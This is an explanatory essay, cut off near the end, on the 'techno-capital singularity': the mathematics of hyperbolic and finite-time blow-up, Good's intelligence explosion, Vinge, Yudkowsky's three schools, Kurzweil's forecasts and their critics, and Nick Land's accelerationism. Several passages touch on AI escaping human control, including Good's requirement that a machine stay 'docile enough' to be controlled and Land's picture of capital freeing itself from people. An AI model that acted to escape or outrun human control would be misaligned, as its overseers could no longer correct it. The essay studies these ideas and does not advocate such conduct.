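# The techno-capital singularity: what the word means in Kurzweil, Land and the critics of runaway growth, and whether the process is harmful

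## Growth, feedback and the mathematical meaning of singularity

The phrase "technocapital singularity" comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land writes in his essay *Meltdown* that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he gave the essay as a talk at the Virtual Futures conference in spring 1994. Techno-capital, with or without the hyphen, means technology and investment treated as a single process in which each enlarges the other. The singularity is the point or period at which that process amplifies itself without depending on human purposes. In Epoch Magazine's similar gloss of Land, economic and technical systems amplify one another until capitalism seems to run as a circuit of its own.

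The phrase "techno-capital singularity" combines three claims: that technology and capital amplify each other, that the amplification becomes explosive, and that the result is bad for people. Each can be true while the next is false. Money in a savings account compounds for decades without growing explosively, and an explosion of output might make everyone rich. A process can also do harm without explosive growth, for example over two centuries of growth at 2 per cent a year.

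### The loop between output and capital

In economics, capital is the stock of things people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, power lines and computers. Investment is the part of a year's output used to enlarge that stock.

Suppose that capital worth 300 produces output worth 100 a year. Its owners invest 20 of that output in new machines, while old machines worth 14 wear out, so the capital stock rises by 6, to 306. If output grows in proportion to capital, next year's output is 102, investment is slightly larger, and the stock rises by slightly more than 6. This is positive feedback, a loop in which an increase causes a further increase. "Positive" does not mean the effect is good, since epidemics also grow through positive feedback. In negative feedback, a change causes something that counteracts it, as when a high wheat price leads more farmers to grow wheat,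 which lowers the price.

The growth rate is the increase over a period divided by the size at the start, in this case 6 over 300, or 2 per cent a year. A quantity growing at a steady 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at a steady 30 per cent doubles in a little over two and a half years. Growth with a constant doubling time is called exponential.

A loop of this kind can run for a very long time without exploding. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work generates data, data makes AI systems better at particular tasks, firms hand more tasks to those systems, and the automated work generates more data. If the capital stock is fixed, automation can eventually reach every task, but slowly. The share of tasks that people still do shrinks as a power of time: if it halves between year 10 and year 20, it halves again only by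 year 40, and then by year 80. If output can also buy more capital, the same loop drives output to infinity in finite time. Whether mutual amplification leads to an explosion therefore depends on how strongly size feeds back into the speed of growth.

### The growth exponent

A single equation covers most of the cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the size of whatever is growing, such as output, the level of technology or a population. The left side is its increase per year. The constant k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the increase depends on the current size. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), and the sign of p − 1 determines which of the three regimes applies.

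With p below 1 the growth rate falls as A gets bigger. At p = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at p = 1/2 it is a quadratic. With p exactly 1 the growth rate stays at k forever and growth is exponential. With p above 1 the growth rate climbs with size. This is hyperbolic growth, and starting from a size A₀ it reaches infinity at a definite date:

t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

Mathematicians call that event a finite-time singularity, or blow-up.

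The regimes have a rough economic meaning. If people buy more machines but the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines less than doubles output, and p is below 1. If output doubles whenever capital doubles, as in the example of the 300, p is 1. If the growing stock of capital also funds research that makes every machine more productive, p can exceed 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate what this requires when AI can do people's work, so that investment can add workers as well as machines. Using an estimate of how fast new ideas get harder to find in the US economy, they conclude that output grows hyperbolically even if doubling all the machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raises output by only about 60 per cent. They caution that such a prediction stretches growth models well beyond the conditions in which economists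 have tested them.

An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a singularity, because machines wear out. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes wear in its equation for capital, and finds that capital reaches infinity only if it starts above a critical threshold. Below that threshold, machines wear out faster than investment replaces them, and the capital stock shrinks.

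To compare the regimes numerically, suppose every curve starts at A = 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, so that k = 0.02.

| Growth exponent | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (straight line) | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.98 | never |
| p = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.96 | 2.22 | never |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 | never |
| p = 1.5 | 1.23 | 2.78 | 3.84 | year 100 |
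| p = 2 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 50.0 | year 50 |

At year 10 the hyperbolic curve is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22. The gap is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, which recessions and revised statistics can easily hide. By year 40 the hyperbolic curve is more than twice as high. The blow-up date, when the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, is also very sensitive to the exponent p. It falls in year 500 at p = 1.1 and in year 25 at p = 3.

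The doubling times explain how a curve can get to infinity by year 50. At p = 2 the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. A quoted "doubling time" therefore needs care when growth is speeding up. A constant rate of 2 per cent implies a doubling time of 35 years, but the first doubling on this curve takes 25 because the rate rises in the meantime. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, count at least three meanings of "doubling time" in their model of AI progress, and the choice among them changes the blow-up date.

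The notation varies between papers, which causes some confusion. Jafari and colleagues write p for the exponent, while the philosopher Toby Ord writes r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Li and colleagues use r for the returns to research, the ratio of how much extra research effort helps (λ) to how fast ideas get harder to find (β). In their equation for AI systems that do all the research on better AI systems, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p passes 1 exactly when the returns to research do. The values they borrow for illustration, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give an exponent of 1.39 and returns of 1.386. These are nearly equal only because β is close to 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent would be 1.5 and the returns 2.

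### Why an infinity is not a forecast

On the p = 2 curve, A is 50 in year 49, about 18,000 one day before year 50, and about 440,000 one hour before. Taken literally, this means the economy grows 24-fold in less than a day, but nobody builds power stations that fast. The equation leaves out construction times, which hardly matters when growth is 2 per cent a year but matters more than anything else in the model near the blow-up date.

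Exponential growth has the same weakness in a milder form, and Ord uses it to show how a model fails. He starts with dA/dt = kA and subtracts a small term for crowding, kA²/M, where M is a very large number. This negative feedback is present from the start but is too small to notice at first. If k is 2 per cent, M is 1,000 and A is 1, growth runs at 1.998 per cent instead of 2. As A approaches M, the two terms cancel and growth stops, so what looked like an exponential was the lower half of an S-curve. Ord expects something similar for hyperbolic growth, though the limit could apply to the speed of growth instead of the size, in which case the curve would eventually become a straight line or an ordinary exponential.

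The blow-up date is therefore the latest moment at which the equation could still describe the world. The equation doesn't show how much earlier it will fail or what comes next. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date implied only that the fit would break down by then. Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes in the infinity. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats endless acceleration as "merely a conceptual idealization", and in the research on AI feedback that Li and colleagues build on, "infinite progress in finite time" is taken as the point where the model breaks down.

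Such a model can still be useful. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time may cover an enormous range of sizes, because so much of the growth happens in that time. Ord counts the model as a success if it fits that range better than an exponential does.

There is one exception, in which a measure can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose an engineer measures a system by the average time between its failures. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some date, this measure goes to infinity, but the success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from the way of measuring. A count of people, chips or factories cannot become infinite in this way.

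### Faster than exponential, with no date

Ord's paper of August 2026 shows that growth can be super-exponential without heading for a singularity. The two are easy to equate because they always occur together in the equation with the exponent p, where any growth that outruns every exponential also becomes infinite at a finite date.

His argument starts by replacing kA^p with an arbitrary rule f(A) for the yearly increase. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting size to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

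t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth, however fast, leads to a singularity only if the integral is finite, in which case its value is the date of the singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth stalls. Jafari and colleagues use the test under its traditional name, the Osgood criterion. For kA^p, the integral gives the earlier formula for the blow-up date when p is above 1 and is infinite otherwise.

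Ord gives dA/dt = A log A as an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. The growth rate is log A, which rises without bound, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also goes to infinity, so A remains finite at every finite time. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Multiplying the right side by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which also has no singularity. Raising the log in A log A to any power above 1 does produce one. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

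Such a rule could arise in practice. Ord imagines a population of AI researchers who improve the systems they run on. Each contributes in proportion to the log of the total population, because the researchers learn a little from one another. He concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this type, and that growth could leave it if ideas get even slightly harder to find. He thinks the range is much wider in models that account for the time each round of improvement takes.

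Growth with a singularity and growth without one can look alike at first. The rule dA/dt = 0.02 A(1 + log A) is a version of Ord's example, with a 1 added so that growth does not begin at zero. It has the same starting point as the table, A = 1 and 2 per cent growth. At year 10 it gives 1.25, the same as the p = 2 curve to two decimal places. At year 50, when the p = 2 curve is infinite, it gives 5.6. It never reaches a singularity, though it grows to about 600 by year 100 and to a 24-digit number by year 200.

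Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the exponent by measuring, from logged data, how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. They would certify a system as safe from runaway when the exponent stays at or below 1. Ord holds that no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity unless the form of the equation is already known, because the blow-up condition depends on the values of f(A) all the way to infinity. The example supports him. Its measured exponent starts at exactly 2 and drifts down towards 1 but never reaches it, so a test for exponents above 1 would always wrongly flag a curve that never blows up. The opposite error is worse for a safety test, and it can happen because a process can show an exponent below 1 for years and pass 1 later. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. Rising growth rates alone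 are weaker evidence than they look, since growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, continued in the same steps, is super-exponential but has no singularity.

### Explosive growth and pernicious growth

Economists mostly use "explosive" to mean growth above a finite threshold, not growth towards infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its highest earlier level, so a rebound after a crash doesn't count. The figure of 30 per cent a year follows earlier work by the researcher Tom Davidson and is roughly ten times the present rate. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The threshold is closer to fifteen times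 the historical trend of 2.07 per cent in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which models a jump to 30 per cent from 2028 as one of its scenarios.

Explosive growth in this sense and a finite-time singularity can each occur without the other. An economy that grew at a steady 30 per cent a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, but its growth would be exponential, with no finite-time singularity. The p = 2 curve leads to a singularity from the start, yet its growth does not reach 30 per cent a year until late in year 47, when the economy is fifteen times its starting size. The double-exponential curve reaches that rate around year 135. Published statistics can directly settle only whether growth has crossed the threshold.

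To call techno-capital pernicious is to say that it does harm through its ordinary working, and not only through accident or misuse. A boiler that might burst is dangerous, but it is pernicious only if its smoke ruins the lungs of people downwind even when it runs as its makers intended.

The value of p doesn't determine whether the process is harmful. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, output explodes while wages stay flat in the long run. Whether people are worse off depends on who owns the capital and what happens to those who own none, and the growth equation includes neither. Harm is also possible without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made AI research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year and bring many of the dangers with it.

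## Singularity in Kurzweil and the futurists before him

Futurists used the word "singularity" long before Land attached it to capital, and they meant several things by it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew on most of these meanings in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and his version became the best known. In his account, market competition pushes technology along a predictable curve that leads to people merging with their machines.

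### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The early use of "singularity" that later writers cite is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's, though Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value but has no limit, not even infinity. Ulam doesn't explain whether the two men had that meaning in mind. It would suit an unpredictable future better than one of merely rapid growth.

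In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He believed that human survival depended on building one early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

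Nobody did, but the missed date barely weakens the argument. A more serious problem is that a machine able to design a better one might still take longer over each successive round, or gain less from it. Good's definition doesn't specify the growth exponent, which determines whether the rounds speed up.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis to prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. He expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than any human, through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already noticed the problem, because their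 most careful extrapolations now ran into something unknowable within decades instead of millions of years.

Vinge distinguished minds that only think faster than humans from minds that think more deeply. A human-level mind running a million times faster would be formidable, but he doubted that a dog's mind, however fast a computer ran it, would reach one human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He thought deeper intelligence was the better guide to what might follow. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and suspected that von Neumann had been thinking only of ordinary progress.

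He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and people would have very powerful machines but no runaway. If a runaway was possible at all, though, he thought competition made it inevitable, because a country that outlawed an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

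### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, separated these ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He attributes to each school a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Yudkowsky describes three schools of thought about the singularity. He associates the first, accelerating change, with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology helps create more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that a world with minds better than ours will differ in kind from the present one, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything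 about such a world. The third school, the intelligence explosion, is associated with Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

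The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI. If Vinge's school is right, nobody can know that. If Good's is right, computers would reach that level long before 2099, because their designers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. The example closely fits Kurzweil, who makes forecasts for 2099.

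Yudkowsky's summary, which describes an absolute barrier to prediction, fits Vinge less well. Vinge says that models fail at the singularity, but he then guesses that the minds beyond it will merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate at very high bandwidth. He seems to have thought that prediction becomes unreliable rather than impossible. The distinction between the schools still holds. In a longer paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky again separates the explosion from a general speeding-up of technology or the economy, and either could happen without the other.

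### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law is that evolution, which for him includes technology, uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. For example, early engineers designed computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors use computers to design new ones. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he described innovation as "multiplicative, not additive".

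In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil calls a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip a paradigm. He accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a levelling-off, after which another takes over. By his count, computing had gone through five paradigms by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

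A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but only if the successors arrive on time. Suppose each paradigm improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. If a new one is ready every 20 years, computing doubles about every two years. If the intervals shrink, growth is faster than exponential, and if no successor arrives, growth levels off. Kurzweil's evidence that successors will keep coming is that they had come four times before. He adds that an evolutionary process creates its own main resource because each generation of tools helps build the next, unlike a population of rabbits in a new country, which eventually runs out of grass.

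For data he plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per $1,000, from the equipment of the 1890 US census onwards. On a logarithmic scale an exponential would be a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The formula he fitted to the data gives these values, with the doubling times worked out from its slope:

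| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

This is a double exponential, like Ord's example, so it never reaches infinity. The second exponential is slow, because the growth rate in the formula takes 57 years to double. Kurzweil claims much more for technology as a whole. He says its rate of progress doubles every decade. A steady ten-year doubling would produce about 15,000 years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the twenty-first century. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he expects the doubling to speed up.

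His mathematical model explains where the second exponential comes from. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W about building computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing that people do. With constant spending, dW/dt is proportional to W, which gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then lets spending N grow exponentially with time:

dW/dt = k e^(at) W, so that W = W₀ exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

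That solution is a double exponential. The one printed in Kurzweil's essay works out to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. This slip matters less than his choice of N, the spending term. In his prose, better computers attract more money, but in his equations spending rises with time alone. If he had made spending proportional to computing power, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and the model would reach infinity at a finite date. He avoids this finite-time singularity by letting capital speed up technology without letting technology attract more capital.

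### The Singularity without an infinity

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound that it represents a rupture" in human history. The rupture is in people's ability to keep up. He says that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Technology would seem to explode to an unaided human, but someone whose thinking had sped up with it might notice no break.

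Kurzweil therefore needs a finite threshold to date the event, and he gets one by comparing machines with brains. He estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, a thousand connections per neuron, and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

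Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. The science writer Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes Kurzweil's repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Kurzweil says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, and he calls this the Singularity. The fitted curve has no special feature in 2045, so a different threshold for how much intelligence counts as a rupture would move the date by years without changing the data.

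Kurzweil's Singularity, unlike Good's, includes a merger of humans and machines. He expected robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, to become practical by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, first to scan the brain in detail and later to add artificial connections to its roughly hundred trillion natural ones. People could also copy their minds into computers. Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he slept would not be him, since he would still be there, and that replacing his neurons one at a time seems to produce the same result as copying. He leaves that puzzle unsolved, but he is more confident that the resulting intelligence would still be human, because it would descend from a civilization of people and machines.

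In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law and both dates. He defined the Singularity more directly as the merger, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He had earlier spoken of a billionfold gain in intelligence, but now wrote of millions of times the computing power of a biological brain.

### Competition as the engine

Kurzweil bases his forecasts mainly on what he calls economic imperative, not on destiny. His example is his own speech-recognition company. Each slightly better version of the software sold more, while the previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price and the company could not give away the one before that. The surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality, and some firms that fell behind went out of business. He argues that millions of small improvements, each made for its own commercial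 reason, add up to the curve, and that to stop it "we would have to repeal capitalism".

Investors pay for the improvements, and wealth is a by-product. Kurzweil expected economic growth to accelerate along with technology and argued that share prices should triple once investors understood this, adding $40 trillion in market value. He says little about who would own the shares. He wants the process to produce a larger human mind, and the money is both a means to that end and a sign that the process is working.

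In Kurzweil's account, technology and capital amplify each other, and he accepts that progress "will literally get out of our control". In 2004 he anticipated technology taking full control of its own development. But he does not think the process is harmful. The dangers he lists are accidents, such as nanobots that replicate without limit, and misuse, such as engineered diseases or devices that spy on people's thoughts. He supports narrow bans, for instance on machines that can reproduce in the wild, but calls a general renunciation of technology "economic suicide". His reassurance that the outcome will be human refers to the machines' origin and doesn't establish that anyone will be able to direct them.

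### Milestones chosen from the present

The claim that all technology accelerates rests partly on lists of great events. In Kurzweil's list, the first cells took billions of years, the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, while paradigm shifts now take a few years. The gaps do get shorter, but a list made looking back from the present would tend to show that even if technology were not accelerating.

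If a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the events converge on the present. A historian who followed the same rule in 1900 would have found history converging on 1900. Real lists of events are also skewed toward the recent past, because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones.

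The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from such data. In work from 2002 onwards he fitted an S-curve to the growth of complexity and placed the present near its middle, where change is fastest and about to slow down. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of the singularity as this point of fastest change, and complains that nothing follows from it. Modis's curve isn't much more reliable than Kurzweil's, because early data constrain the upper half of an S-curve poorly and both men depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a milestone. This dependence on judgement removes most of the support for acceleration across all of history, but it doesn't affect the computer data, since people can measure speed and price without deciding which inventions were important.

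### Computing and growth since 2001

The computing forecasts have therefore had the fairest test, and they have held up in part. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and the fastest machines did so in about 2012. The $1,000 forecast for 2023 was further off. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600. It performs roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic used for neural networks, which is about a fiftieth of his figure per $1,000.

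A fiftyfold gap would be a short delay on Kurzweil's curve, which doubles in less than a year. But the doubling time has lengthened. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who studied graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 for the research group Epoch AI, found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that pace the gap takes 14 years to close. Computing kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate, which Kurzweil expected to rise exponentially too, fell. AI developers made up for it by buying far more chips. In Kurzweil's model, V grew more slowly than he expected, and N, the spending, accounted for more of the growth in computing.

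Kurzweil's curve for the computing power that $1,000 buys could not have lasted through the 21st century. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer of any design could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2090, although he wrote that his models would not reach physical limits until after 2100.

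Kurzweil's economic forecast did much worse. He expected the underlying growth rate to double about every decade. From 3.5 per cent, which he says the Federal Reserve considered a safe rate, growth would reach 14 per cent by 2020 and about 21 per cent in 2026. US growth has mostly stayed between 2 and 3 per cent, and the IMF's figure for the world this year is 3.1. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics miss improvements in quality, but the estimates he cites would add only about one percentage point a year. Technology can evidently accelerate for a quarter of a century while economic growth stays quite ordinary.

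### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked a different premise in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware is useless without software of human quality, and that writing such software would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They called this the complexity brake.

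Kurzweil replied the same month that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain's design. He had already argued in his 2001 essay that the human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the initial design of a brain fits into roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. On his account, the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating simple patterns and from learning.

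The genome's size limits the length of the recipe, but Allen and Greaves were right that it doesn't limit how hard it is to work out what the recipe makes, because a genome only produces a brain with the help of cells, a body and years of experience. Their premise that software must wait for brain science has fared badly, however. People built language models without a theory of human thought, using fairly short programs that adjust billions of numbers to fit enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had mentioned training neural networks on language as one route, but he called copying the brain the most compelling one, and brain scans have contributed little to language models.

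The brake is real. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress continued because companies paid for the extra researchers. This is compatible with Kurzweil's second loop, but it means the curve depends on continued funding.

Becker objects to Kurzweil calling an exponential trend a "law" and treating it as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Exponential trends end, Becker argues, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held because an industry worked to sustain it. Kurzweil agrees that every paradigm ends, so they disagree about whether a successor must always appear. Four past successions are encouraging evidence that another may follow, but they don't show that one must, and no law of physics requires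 it. Becker is less fair to Kurzweil when he explains the word "singularity" by a function, here the rate of progress, that breaks down as it approaches infinity, because Kurzweil had rejected that reading in 2001.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

How accurate Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks depends on the version. In an older version, a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations mistook GPT-4.5, a language model that had been told to adopt a persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much harder test, with two-hour interviews. It now looks quite possible that Kurzweil will win before the end of 2029, which few specialists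 would have said in 2001.

"Everything that any human being can do" is a higher standard. Kurzweil included artistic ability, responding properly to emotion and "physically moving through the world" in his account of human-level intelligence. The best AI systems of late 2026 outperform most specialists on tests of mathematics and programming, but no robot has the all-round physical competence of an ordinary plumber or nurse. The date could still prove right by this standard, but only if robotics advances much further in three years than it has so far.

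The merger is further off. The brain implants now in human trials require surgery and record from a few thousand electrodes at most, and nobody has built a nanobot that can work among the brain's hundred trillion connections. If AI meets Kurzweil's standard by 2029 and the implants don't keep pace, the result would be closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to the Singularity Kurzweil describes. People would have no part in the machines' improvement and would depend on the machines being docile.

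## Singularity in Nick Land: capital as a process that improves itself

For Land, the thing that improves itself is the economy, rather than a machine, as for Good, or a person merged with machines, as for Kurzweil. He treats saving, building, selling and inventing as one system that keeps getting better at growing, and he regards that system as an artificial intelligence in the making. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), Linartas Tuomas's study of Land's idea of capital in the Lithuanian philosophy journal *Problemos*, cites an interview in which Land calls capitalism and AI the same phenomenon. A market tries many methods, keeps the ones that pay and spends the proceeds on further trials, so in a loose sense it solves problems that none of its participants set out to solve.

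Land developed the idea over more than twenty years. *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994) mix philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, and Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited the collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011), call such essays "theory-fictions". The most famous sentence of *Machinic Desire* describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Read as a metaphor rather than as science fiction, this means that a self-reinforcing process can look in hindsight as if its result had been steering it from the start. *Teleoplexy* (2014) and *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) are easier to read as arguments.

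### What Land took from others

Land took his basic distinction from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near one temperature. Engineers mostly value that kind of loop and treat a runaway process as a fault, but Land prefers the runaway. Triple Ampersand (2025) explains that in *Machinic Desire* he divides processes into "cybernegative" ones that restore balance and "cyberpositive" ones that escape it. He uses the term "Human Security System" for people's resistance to what comes from outside, which in his scheme works like a thermostat.

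He found the same contrast in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Their word "deterritorialization" means loosening something from the place, custom or rule that held it. When landlords enclosed common land and villagers left for factory towns, the villagers' labour was no longer tied to the village and the lord, and any employer could buy it. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism also ties things down again, for example to the nation or the family, which they called reterritorialization. Land equates deterritorialization with positive feedback and calls it "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

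Accelerationism, the view that people should intensify capitalism's upheavals instead of resisting them, takes its motto from the same book. Deleuze and Guattari ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or go further into it. They suggest going further, and credit Nietzsche with the advice to "accelerate the process".

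Tuomas thinks Land reads Deleuze and Guattari selectively. Their machines were not cybernetic devices in the ordinary sense, and by 1980 they were warning that deterritorialization could have bad results, a warning Land dismissed. They also hoped that groups of people would free themselves from the structures of capital, whereas Land describes capital freeing itself from people.

Land draws on an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx supported free trade because it broke up old nations, sharpened the conflict between workers and owners, and so hastened a revolution. Land keeps the idea of acceleration but not the expectation that workers would take over at the end. Marx's *Capital* contains a closer precedent. A merchant who buys in order to sell starts with money and ends with more money, which he can use to begin again, so the circuit has no natural stopping point. Marx called value in this movement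 an "automatic subject". He argued that competition compels owners to reinvest, since an owner who doesn't loses to one who does.

The last ingredient comes from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued that people produce more by working indirectly, which he called roundabout production. One of his examples is a farmer who needs water. He can walk to the spring whenever he is thirsty, or he can hollow out logs and lay a channel to his house. Suppose the walking takes an hour a day and the channel takes 60 hours to build. After two months, the channel has saved as much time as it took to build, and the farmer has a spare hour a day to build something else. In building the channel, he saves, because he gives up present comfort, and improves his technique at the same time.

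Land concludes in *Teleoplexy* that once capital is growing in earnest, technology and economics are only formally distinct. He calls the combined process "techonomic" and defines acceleration as the time-structure of capital accumulation. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* connects the second half of "techonomic" with Nomic, a game in which the players' moves change the rules. The comparison fits Land well, because ordinary growth adds more machines of the same kind, while the process he describes also changes how machines are designed, financed and sold.

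### A singularity dated 2012

In the 1990s Land gave the singularity a date. The text of *Meltdown* on a site of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group around Land and Sadie Plant at Warwick, lists "compression thresholds" on the way to "terrestrial meltdown singularity": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by three dots.

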